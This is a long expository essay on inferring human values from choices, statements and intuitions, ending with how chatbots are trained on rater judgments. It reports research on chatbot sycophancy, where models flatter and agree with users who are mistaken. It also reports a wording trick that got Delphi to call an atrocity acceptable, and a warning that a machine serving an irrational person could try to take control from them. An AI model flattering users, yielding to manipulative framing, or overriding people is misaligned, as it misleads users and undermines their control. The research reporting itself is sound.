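Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, which sets a minimum length. The three explanations in the table are barely longer than that minimum. Adding "and she values whatever she does" or "and she values nothing" to a program for the shopper's behaviour takes only a few more lines.

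The explanation most people would accept is probably much longer, because it has to specify her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of this bias would have to state how strong it is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short programs therefore counts against the explanation most people would accept.

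Simplicity also fails to distinguish that explanation from its opposite, in which the shopper's values and her way of deciding, including its biases, are both reversed. Both explanations lead to identical behavior, and the opposite one takes only two extra minus signs to describe.

The proof holds only for programming languages that the authors consider reasonable, because the length of a program depends on the language. They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible explanation is long. But the argument about the minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

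*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether to treat patients who might be ill. If she treats everyone whose chance of illness is above 20%, she apparently regards a missed illness as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because at that threshold 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. If every patient were clearly ill or clearly well, she would make the same decisions whatever her trade-off, so uncertain cases reveal more about her values. The paper proves that an observer can sometimes recover the exact trade-off even when the person does not decide optimally.

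The framework assumes that the doctor is trying to avoid both kinds of mistake, so this is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. A doctor who wanted to harm her patients but was perversely bad at it would make the same decisions.

### Deciding which acts are mistakes

An observer who infers values from behaviour has to assume which acts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and argue that no amount of observation can supply it. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree. For example, if a friend orders a third dessert and gets a stomach ache, people assume that the stomach ache was a mistake rather than her goal.

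Evans and colleagues built one such assumption into an algorithm, that people may give in to temptation. In their formula, a reward d days away is worth 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so a person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth $3.20 and $3.40, so she prefers to wait for the $110, but when the 30 days have passed she switches to the $100.

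In one test case, someone walks through a small town to get lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. In three trips the walker eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by a longer route that avoids the shop. A researcher who assumed only random errors would infer a preference for doughnuts. The detour suggests otherwise, because a person who expected to resist the doughnuts would not need it. The algorithm put the probability that the walker prefers the café at 59%.

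Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people what the walker preferred, and 54% said the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Another experiment provides better support. In it, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated several explanations of the walker's route. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

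In this study, the researchers test the algorithm by how well it agrees with onlookers' stated judgments about a person's values. But onlookers can be wrong about a stranger's values, and the researchers list finding an alternative standard as a priority. The person's own statement is a more direct source. If the smoker says he wishes he could stop, he is telling the observer to count his smoking as a mistake.

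People's stated wishes can change what we infer from their choices. Suppose a shopper's receipts show that she buys cheap eggs from caged hens, and two explanations are equally likely: she cares more about the hens but gives in to the low price, or she cares more about the money. She then says she wishes she bought cage-free eggs. If 90% of people of the first kind would say this and only 10% of the second kind would, the probability that she cares more about the hens rises from 50% to 90%.

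Her answer is much less informative if people like to sound kind. If 60% of those who care more about the money would also say they wished they bought cage-free eggs, the chance rises only to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). Asking her again would not help, because the same wish to sound kind would lead her to give the same answer. A researcher could not tell from her receipts whether 10% or 60% is the right figure. The researcher could look for other clues, such as differences between anonymous and public answers, but would still have to decide which answers to believe.

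Judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even a person's assessment of her own values can depend on the order in which questions are asked.

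Both kinds of error cause practical problems. If a company assumes that people make no mistakes, it may show them manipulative adverts and conclude from the resulting sales that they love the product. If a developer sees mistakes too readily, an assistant might keep buying the shopper expensive eggs and treat each complaint about the bill as another mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine trying to serve an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from them.

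### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well an AI system could act for people given either their past choices or a written description of what they wanted. They recruited American adults online and kept 267 after excluding those who had pasted text into their answers or written nothing informative.

Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment and a gamble on a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the task. They had a reason to write clearly, because their bonus might depend on a lottery that an agent had picked for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

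The researchers gave the participant's first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They gave another copy only her instructions. Both copies then predicted her 13 new choices.

| What the AI agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
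| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The language model predicted more accurately from a person's choices than from human-written instructions. The difference is statistically clear but small, at about four extra correct predictions in every 130. Compared with having no information about the person, though, the instructions raised accuracy by six percentage points and the choices by nine. A conventional economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, was right 75% of the time, so the language model had no special advantage in using the data.

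Two past choices on the harder questions were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions. Choices on two easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers such questions the same way.

Ellis and Huang think the written instructions did worse because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Instructions that Claude wrote from a participant's 13 choices worked about as well as the choices themselves, so text can convey the necessary information. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' and mentioned expected value much more often. But Claude based them on the same choices they were compared with, so this result does not show that people could have written equally good instructions by thinking harder.

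Predictions from choices had the largest advantage over predictions from instructions for people whose decisions did not fit the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer the larger one when both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. The experiment could detect up to four such patterns in each person. Each pattern lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by about 4.1 points and from choices by about 2.6. The two methods were about equally accurate for people who showed none of these patterns.

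The choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants were poor at telling which group they were in. When Ellis and Huang asked them to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom the agents differed in accuracy picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when the agent had both a participant's choices and their instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference reflects how the companies train their models, though they did not test this.

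The scoring favours choice data because agents were marked correct for predicting participants' later choices. Any habit or misunderstanding that affected both rounds therefore counted as part of a participant's preferences. Suppose a woman writes that she always wants the highest average payment, but in both rounds she takes a safer lottery in four of the 13 pairs because she misjudges the odds. An agent that copies her choices could score 13 out of 13, while one that follows her instructions would score nine. If someone explained those four lotteries to her, she might well say that the second agent had served her better.

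The experiment also tested choices about risk rather than morality. People have little reason to be ashamed of liking a gamble, and nobody else gains or loses by it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that temptation or a wish to look good could make stated and revealed preferences differ, and that it may then be unclear which are the person's true preferences. An assistant trained on the shopper's receipts would probably predict her egg purchases next month better than one that followed her written instructions, but only because she will probably buy the same carton again.

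## Arguments over which response has authority

Even if someone could perfectly predict the shopper's next purchase, she would still have to decide which eggs to buy, and whether to trust her flinch, her habit or her opinion when they disagree. Philosophers have long argued about which kind of response deserves authority. One question is whether a response is likely to be morally right. Another is whether it shows what the person values, which it can do even when it is wrong; a racist's contempt, for example, may fully reflect his values. Most of the arguments address the first question, but they also bear on the second because people often disown a reaction when they learn what caused it.

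### Debunking an intuition

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, offers one for the trolley cases:

1. As Greene proposed, people judge the footbridge and the switch differently because only the footbridge sets off a strong emotional aversion.
2. They have this aversion because humans and their ancestors lived in small groups for most of their history and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling.
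3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible two hundred years ago.
4. The difference between people's reactions is therefore no reason to think that the cases differ morally.

Step 1 relies on evidence from Greene's early brain scans and response times, which later work has weakened. Step 3 is a moral claim, and Singer presents it as one. He also gives an evolutionary explanation for the habit of returning favours, noting that monkeys may attack those that accept grooming and never return it, but he says that such explanations justify nothing.

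Singer concludes that people should push the stranger, since one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He answers the objection that this is also an intuition by saying that, if so, it is a "rational intuition" of a different kind. Natural selection gave people little concern for strangers as such, so he thinks evolution is unlikely to have produced the idea that every stranger's life counts equally. He compares this idea to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that no individual's good matters more than any other's from the point of view of the universe.

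Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, doubts that an evolutionary origin discredits a moral judgment. People's capacity for arithmetic presumably evolved too, and nobody distrusts arithmetic for that reason. A judgment can have both an evolutionary origin and a rational basis. Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed more careful arguments from evolution, but these apply to all moral judgments, including the judgment that five deaths are worse than one.

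Appeals to culture have the same difficulty. Singer suggests that many people hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because they grew up in a society shaped by Christianity. The philosopher Folke Tersman replied that many of the abstract principles Singer prefers also belong to the Christian heritage. Anyone who uses cultural origins to discredit one set of intuitions therefore needs a further reason for keeping the other.

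### Morally irrelevant factors

Berker thinks Singer and Greene have a better argument, which does not depend on where the intuitions came from. It concerns what they respond to now:

1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is "up close and personal".
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal is morally irrelevant.
3. These intuitions therefore respond to something morally irrelevant.
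4. They therefore carry no moral weight, whereas utilitarian intuitions do.

He doubts the first premise because of a case Frances Kamm invented, in which five people are sitting on a turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by turning it, but it will then hit and kill a bystander. This is a close-range killing, yet Kamm thinks it permissible. Deontologists also object to lying and breaking promises, which need not involve physical contact. A more accurate account of what their intuitions respond to might identify something that does seem to matter, and then the second premise would fail.

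Berker also denies that the last step follows. A deontologist can likewise object that utilitarian intuitions overlook something relevant, such as that the five people are separate persons whose lives cannot simply be added up. Each side would then be accusing the other of missing what matters, as they did before the brain-imaging studies.

His main objection is that the neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument, which would be just as strong without the word "emotional" in its first premise. The argument depends on the second premise, which is itself a moral intuition.

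Greene replied in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he circulated as work in progress in 2010. He agrees that no moral conclusion follows from scientific findings alone, but he argues that the findings can help support one. In his example, research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. If juries ought to treat race as irrelevant, then some of their decisions are unfair. No experiment supports that moral premise, but nobody could draw the conclusion without the research. He adds that his argument rests on a psychological theory, for which brain scans are only one kind of evidence.

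Greene seems to be right about this, and Berker helps his case by accepting that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with his bare hands or from a distance. Berker only doubts that anything so crude explains deontological judgments. Experiments can investigate that disagreement, because it is about what causes people's judgments. In experiments that Greene and colleagues published in 2009, people objected more to a harm that involved "personal force", which roughly means pushing someone directly rather than harming him by means such as a switch. Doubts about whether the push would save the five accounted for only about a tenth of the difference between the switch and footbridge ratings. Berker answers that the study left obvious alternatives untested. People might object just as much to forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint or tricking him into stepping backwards, and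 then muscle power would not explain their objection.

The jury argument is persuasive because nearly everyone, probably including most jurors, already accepts that race should not matter. A debunking argument about the footbridge would be similarly persuasive to a woman who refuses to push but agrees, when asked, that direct physical contact is irrelevant, because her own view gives her grounds to set the reaction aside. It would do little to persuade someone who says she objects to using a man's body as a brake, because evidence about muscle power would not undermine that objection unless it also showed it to be a rationalisation.

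### Unfamiliar problems

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, also makes an argument that does not depend on first deciding which features of a case matter. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for scenes the manufacturer expected, such as portraits. The manual mode is slower but can handle any scene. He argues that moral reactions are automatic settings that evolution, culture and personal experience have shaped. He calls a problem "unfamiliar" if none of these sources has given people adequate experience with it. In his view, it would be a "cognitive miracle" if automatic reactions to such problems were reliably good, so people should rely more on conscious reasoning. Greene thinks this favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

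He suggests that disagreement is a sign that a moral problem is unfamiliar. If two people agree on the facts but not on what to do, they probably have conflicting intuitions, and at least one person's automatic setting is misfiring. Since neither can tell whose is misfiring, both should trust their intuitions less.

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, asks what makes a problem unfamiliar and whether moral problems can be unfamiliar at all. Singer holds that the footbridge case provokes a strong reaction because it resembles violence that our ancestors faced even before they were human. Greene's argument requires the case to be unfamiliar, and hardly anyone has met a situation in which shoving a person to his death saves five others. The principle can't be applied until someone decides whether to classify the case by the familiar shove or the unfamiliar result.

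Quick reactions can also work in new situations. People easily recognise a walking human figure from a few moving points of light, which their ancestors never had to do. Conscious reasoning can go badly wrong on new problems too, so evidence that intuition is unreliable on them does not show that reasoning is better.

A modest version of the view survives these objections. In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman notes that Greene himself advises people to trust their intuitions in everyday dealings but to reason more about contested policy questions. Freiman argues that intuition is a good guide to personal conduct even by utilitarian standards. On this advice, the shopper could trust her discomfort about breaking a promise to a neighbour, but she should think through the ballot measure on cages. She should also distrust her lack of feeling in front of the egg shelf,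 because nothing in human history would have prepared her to react to a carton of eggs from a shed of thousands of hens.

### Intuition as a learned skill

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, disputes the assumption behind all these arguments that intuitions are fairly crude. He cites neuroscience research that describes the emotional system as a flexible learning system, rather than one that simply responds whenever the right trigger appears. On this view, a good moral intuition resembles an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse, which she may have before she can name a symptom.

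This account is more generous than the earlier one, in which childhood punishment attaches a negative value to shoving. Ordinary reactions suggest it is at least partly right. Hardly anyone hesitates to shove a stranger out of the path of a car, or recoils at seeing someone else do it. People therefore seem to react to a shove's purpose and effects, not just to the movement.

In a later reply to Railton, Greene accepts that intuitions can be intelligent but says that good ones need representative experience and training that rewards the right responses. The nurse has both, because she sees many patients and finds out which deteriorate. Intuitions about the footbridge case fail the first condition, because in real life pushing people off high places does not save anybody. Intuitions about public controversies often fail the second. If a person's friends approve of her whenever she shares their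 indignation, she will come to feel it more quickly and surely, whether or not it is justified.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a similar argument against philosophers who use Railton's view to defend their methods. Sophisticated learning may have produced an intuition, but they still need to give a reason to trust it. Requiring this for every intuition may be too demanding, because nobody could begin to reason about morality without relying on some of them, but it is reasonable when the learner has had little useful feedback. The shopper, for example, will never see how her purchase affects a hen, whereas a man who makes a cruel joke may see his friend's face fall and learn from it.

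Railton's account is also attractive because it suggests how intuitions can reveal what a person values. A reaction that draws on years of experience may reflect concerns she has never put into words, and an interviewer who recorded only her principles would miss them.

### Huckleberry Finn and a landlord

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's conscience troubles him because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner and ought to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaway slaves approach, he means to give Jim up but can't, and lies to protect him. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong. He also thinks he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever is most convenient.

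In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) treats Huck's dilemma as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, meaning one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of. Huck knows only the principles of rural Missouri, where owning a slave is like owning anything else, and it never occurs to him to question them. He acts on his sympathy instead, and readers are glad. Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who he thinks let a bad morality override his sympathy.

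Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck Finn deserves praise for helping Jim. In her account, his time on the raft has taught him to see Jim as a person with hopes and fears like his own, although he could not say so. Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him, so Huck is responding to a good moral reason without recognising it as one. Someone moved by a passing soft mood would not deserve praise. Huck sincerely judges that helping Jim is wrong, but if Arpaly is right, that judgment is a poor guide to what he cares about.

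Huck's case is not enough to show that feelings in general reveal a person's values better than principles do. A landlord might have grown up among people who despised Roma families, then thought about it as an adult and sincerely come to believe that everyone deserves equal treatment. When a Roma couple ask about an empty flat, he feels a rush of contempt, tells them it has been taken, and is ashamed that evening. Like Huck, he has acted on a feeling against his stated principle and thinks he has done wrong. If Huck's feeling shows his real values because he acted on it over his principle, then the landlord's contempt shows his real values too.

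Arpaly's account can distinguish Huck from the landlord, since Huck's sympathy responds to a good reason and the landlord's contempt does not. But this distinction is about who deserves praise, and drawing it requires knowing which reasons are good, because a person can care deeply about something bad.

A neutral test that favors whichever response a person worked out for himself gives the welcome answer for both Huck and the landlord. Huck absorbed his principle from the society around him and gained his sympathy through his own experience. The landlord absorbed his contempt and reached his principle by thinking. But the test would favor contempt in a man whose parents taught him to treat everyone alike and who talked himself out of it at forty.

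### Reflective equilibrium

In Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, a person starts from her considered judgments and looks for principles that fit them. Where they conflict, she may revise either, so neither feelings nor principles have final authority. She continues until her principles and judgments agree.

Suppose the shopper judges that it is wrong to kick a dog and wrong to cage a hen, but acceptable to test a life-saving drug on mice. She tries the principle that nobody should make an animal suffer for human benefit. It fits the first two judgments but rules out the drug test. She is more confident in her view of the test than in the principle, so she keeps the view and adds an exception for large benefits. The revised principle counts against her buying cheap eggs, unless saving $50 a year is a large benefit. She has to change the principle again or change her mind about the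 eggs.

Rawls modelled reflective equilibrium on science, where researchers fit theories to data and sometimes discard data that look mistaken. Singer thinks this is a bad comparison. A scientific theory is meant to explain observations, but a moral theory is meant to establish what people ought to do, and it might be the best theory even if it contradicted all their intuitions. He argues that treating prior judgments as data gives an unearned advantage to whatever people already believe.

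Norman Daniels defends a *wide* version of the method, in which a person also considers background theories and arguments against her intuitions, including debunking arguments. Singer has no objection if "wide" means that the person may end up rejecting all her ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks the method is then nearly empty, since almost any way of thinking about ethics would count as using it.

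His criticism is strong if the aim is to find out what is right, but weaker if the aim is to find out what the shopper values, because an account of her values should start from her own judgments. The drawback is that the method gives a cruel person no reason to revise his views if his judgments and principles all support each other.

### The fully informed self

Other philosophers have tried to say what a person would want if she knew more. Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. Her rational desires are those that survive. A shopper's desire for cheap eggs would fail the test if it vanished after she properly took in how the hens live.

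Railton, who later defended intuition, added a refinement in the 1980s by asking what the fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want, rather than what she would want for herself. Someone who knew everything about her own health would not want to see a doctor, but she would want her ignorant self to make an appointment.

These theories are appealing because people often say that they would have chosen differently if they had known, and the theories make that thought precise. David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the relevant knowledge at once. A person may have to live a way of life to know what it is like, and living one life can make another impossible to appreciate. Someone who has toured the world as a musician cannot also know how convent life feels to a nun who has never wanted anything else. She would have to forget the touring to have the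 nun's experience, and then she would be unable to compare the two.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that that much information would change a person's character and concerns as well as her beliefs, possibly so much that the actual person would have no reason to defer to her informed self. The shopper's informed counterpart might have become numb to suffering after taking in the lives of a million hens. A defender of the theory could specify that she keeps her present temperament, but would then have to decide which of her traits to keep, and information alone cannot settle that.

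The objections count most against the claim that full information *defines* what is good for someone. They do not discredit the ordinary practice of finding out more before deciding, since the shopper who learns what "barn eggs" means is still recognizably the same person.

### Different routes, different endings

Even a modest amount of reflection can lead to different conclusions depending on what a person experiences first. The shopper's revised principle allowed animals to suffer for large benefits, but she still has to decide whether $50 a year is large. If she first spends a month helping a friend who can barely feed her children, she may decide that it is, and conclude that people should not feel guilty about buying cheap eggs. If she first visits a farm, she may decide that $50 is trivial and stop buying them. In either case, she could then have the other experience and fit it into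 the view she already has. Either order would leave her with a consistent set of principles and judgments that she approves of.

Singer raises a similar worry about whole societies. In Rawls's later work, people construct principles of justice from their conception of themselves and their relation to society. People with different conceptions might construct different principles, and nobody could then call one set true and the other false.

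A defender of reflection can reply that the shopper stopped too soon, and that both routes would lead her to the same conclusion if she continued. Perhaps they would, and if every reasonable route led her to oppose cages, that would be an excellent reason to say she values the welfare of hens. But if the routes lead to different conclusions, there is no single answer to what she would think on reflection, and someone who reports one has chosen a route for her.

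### Constructed preferences

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, and that the question affects which preference they form. This raises a more general doubt about the theories discussed so far, which assume that a person already has values that a response expresses well or badly.

In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic found in experiments that many people choose a safer bet, such as a 90% chance of winning $10, over a riskier one, such as a 10% chance of winning $100, but put a higher price on the riskier bet. They found these *preference reversals* again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

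A person who reverses in this way can lose money by following her own answers. For example, she might price the safer bet at $8 and the riskier one at $12, but prefer the safer one when choosing between them. She would then pay $12 for the riskier bet, trade it for the safer one, and sell that for $8, leaving her with neither bet and $4 less than she started with.

Random error cannot easily explain this, because the answers err in a consistent direction. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize, because both are sums of money, whereas the chance of winning has more influence when they choose. If so, neither answer is an imprecise report of a preference that already existed. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as they are, the second says he calls them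 as he sees them, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

The third umpire's claim is too strong for most of life. Nobody constructs a preference for $10 over $5, and people who have thought about an issue for years usually have a view of it before anyone asks. People are more likely to construct a preference when a question is new or calls for an unfamiliar comparison. The shopper may have cared about animals since childhood but have no idea how many cents per egg a hen's freedom is worth to her until she takes a survey, so she may construct that figure as she answers.

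Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded in 1993 that people who measure values should work like architects building something defensible, not like archaeologists uncovering what is already there. The shopper could consider several ways of putting the question, see where her answers conflict and decide what to do about it. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that it openly treats the result as partly new. It would be wrong to report the number as something she had in mind all along, but some ways of reaching it are better than others. A method that never mentioned the hens, for example, would leave out the one thing she was sure she cared about.

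### Whose true self?

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested how people decide which side of a conflicted person is the real one. In their first study, observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In the second, these judgments depended on the observers' own moral values, so people who disagreed about what was good also tended to disagree about who someone really was.

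In the third study, the researchers varied whether a belief or a feeling prompted the behaviour. In both cases, observers saw the true self in the side they approved of, so they do not seem to hold a general theory that feelings are more authentic than beliefs, or the reverse.

That would explain why Huck and the landlord seem so different. Readers who approve of helping Jim say that Huck's sympathy shows his real values and his conscience is only what he was taught in Missouri. The same readers are likely to call the landlord's principle his real view and his contempt a leftover from childhood. An observer who shared the prejudices of either town might say the opposite with equal confidence.

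These experiments studied only how observers attribute values, so they do not show that nobody has real ones. Some participants may also have taken "true self" to mean something like "best self", in which case their answers were reasonable. But the results make an observer's sense of having found someone's deepest values very weak evidence of what those values are. Before relying on that sense, an observer could imagine that the feeling and the principle had switched sides, and ask whether she would still pick the same kind of response. If not, she is probably expressing a moral opinion about the two sides, which may be correct but needs a moral argument to support it.

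Claims about someone's real values are easier to assess when the speaker specifies what "values" means. Said of a shopper who buys the cheap carton of eggs, "she really values hens" could mean that she would vote to ban cages, that she regrets her purchases, or that she would still oppose cages after visiting a farm and hearing from people who can barely afford eggs. Each of these could be true while the others are false. The shopper may also favour her own better side when she says that buying the cheap carton doesn't reflect who she really is. But unlike an observer, she can make that statement truer by buying different eggs.

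## AI systems trained on quick judgments and on behaviour

AI companies seldom decide before training which of a person's responses to treat as authoritative. They mostly use quick opinions about a system's answers and records of what people click on, because they can collect these in large numbers.

### From a comparison to a trained chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model trained to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Its developers usually then train it on example answers to imitate, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and after that on comparisons between answers. Suppose the shopper asks a chatbot whether it is all right to keep buying eggs from caged hens.

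1. The chatbot writes two replies. Reply A tells her that she has a budget to keep to and shouldn't feel guilty. Reply B describes how the hens live and what the other eggs would cost her. A paid rater reads both and clicks on the one she thinks is better.
2. The developers collect thousands of such choices and fit a reward model to them, usually with the noisy-choice formula. If 59% of raters choose A, the reward model learns to score A about 0.36 higher than B, because ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36.
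3. The chatbot writes more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The last step can turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the standard penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of reply A over reply B by e^(d/λ), where d is the difference in their scores and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the two replies were initially equally likely and λ = 1, the chatbot would give reply A 59% of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. If λ = 0.1, it would give reply A 97% of the time, and the 41% of raters who preferred B would have almost no influence on what the shopper reads.

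The rater's click is a stated judgment, usually made quickly. She did not ask the question and will not buy the eggs, and if reply B gives the wrong price for cage-free eggs, she may not have time to notice. The click also does not record her reasons. She might have chosen reply A because it was kind or short, or because she eats caged eggs herself.

### Do raters reward flattery?

Many researchers blame such comparisons for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in three public collections of human comparisons. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to grade each reply on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The table compares the replies people preferred with those they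 rejected.

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless, because a good reply should agree with a user who is right. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader classed as invalid, people on Chatbot Arena still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, but annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

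Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the different instructions put people in different roles, though they did not test this by giving the same people both sets. If they are right, a rater's distance from the question can be an advantage. People on Chatbot Arena compare replies to their own prompts, and few people enjoy being told that they treated a friend badly. A paid annotator has nothing to gain from the answer, which is one of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment.

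A language model decided which moral claims were "invalid", which is itself a moral judgment. Its decisions matched the majority view of three of the researchers in 92% of 299 test cases, so they probably reflect the researchers' judgment fairly well, but other people might have classified some of the claims differently.

A weak preference in the data could still have a large effect. Among the HH-RLHF pairs in which one reply was more agreeable, people preferred that reply 59% of the time, the same figure as in the egg example. Replies differ in many other ways, so training on this collection would not necessarily push agreement up to 97%. Finding out whether it does would require testing trained models.

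Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. One of their three sycophancy tests measures how often a model flatters people who ask for advice, for example by accepting a doubtful premise or avoiding direct guidance. The models did this in 41–53% of cases before any fine-tuning and in 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then raised or lowered the rate by no more than four points. It increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

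Most of the flattery in these models was therefore present before they were trained on anyone's preferences. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example answers is more to blame than users' tastes.

One of their tests counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such a count mixes how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with, and that the later stages of training mostly change the firmness. The count could therefore stay level while the model's response to pressure changed. This objection doesn't apply to the advice test, where the pattern is clearest. However, all three models are far smaller than commercial chatbots, and a company that gave more weight to users' approval might get a different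 result.

### Collections of moral verdicts

Other researchers asked people for moral verdicts directly. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

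Every question forced a choice, so a visitor who thought a car should ignore a pedestrian's sex or social status could not say so, and another forty million decisions in the same format would not have revealed that view. In a 2020 reply, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option of treating both sides equally, and most people chose it for characteristics like these. The original answers may still have been sincere, since someone can want cars to ignore social status and yet favour the doctor when nothing else separates two pedestrians. But an engineer who programmed that preference into a car would be building something most people reject.

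The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 short scenarios with labels from crowdworkers. Researchers used it to test whether language models could predict ordinary moral judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues left out scenarios on which people disagreed, because a test needs an answer key. A model could therefore score well without being tested on close cases, where people most often disagree with each other and contradict themselves.

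Delphi gave moral verdicts of its own. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million human judgments and put it online in 2021. The public soon found that wording could distort its verdicts, and that adding a phrase like "if it makes everybody happy" could get an atrocity judged acceptable. The journal version, published in 2025, describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of participants in the United States. It reports that Delphi handled new situations better than ordinary language models did, but had limited awareness of other cultures and absorbed common biases.

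The 2025 paper presents Delphi as an application of Rawls's ideas. The crowdworkers met some of Rawls's conditions, since they were presumably calm and had no stake in the cases. But they were not well informed, because they had only one sentence about each case, and nothing in the task encouraged them to take their time. Delphi therefore learned what Americans tend to say about a brief description, which may differ from what they would say after thinking it over.

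### Which patient would a chatbot choose?

General-purpose chatbots have largely replaced systems like Delphi, and people now ask them moral questions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the kind of kidney decisions that Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had given people. The Penn State-led study took its human answers from earlier experiments and appeared at a conference in June 2026.

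When one patient was better in every respect, the models agreed with people almost perfectly. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority. They agreed less when the only difference was the number of dependants. Most people favour the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

The larger differences appeared when the models had to weigh one consideration against another. In one experiment, 289 people judged all 28 pairings of eight patients, who were either 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age before drinking, but they might, for example, choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the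 lighter drinker.

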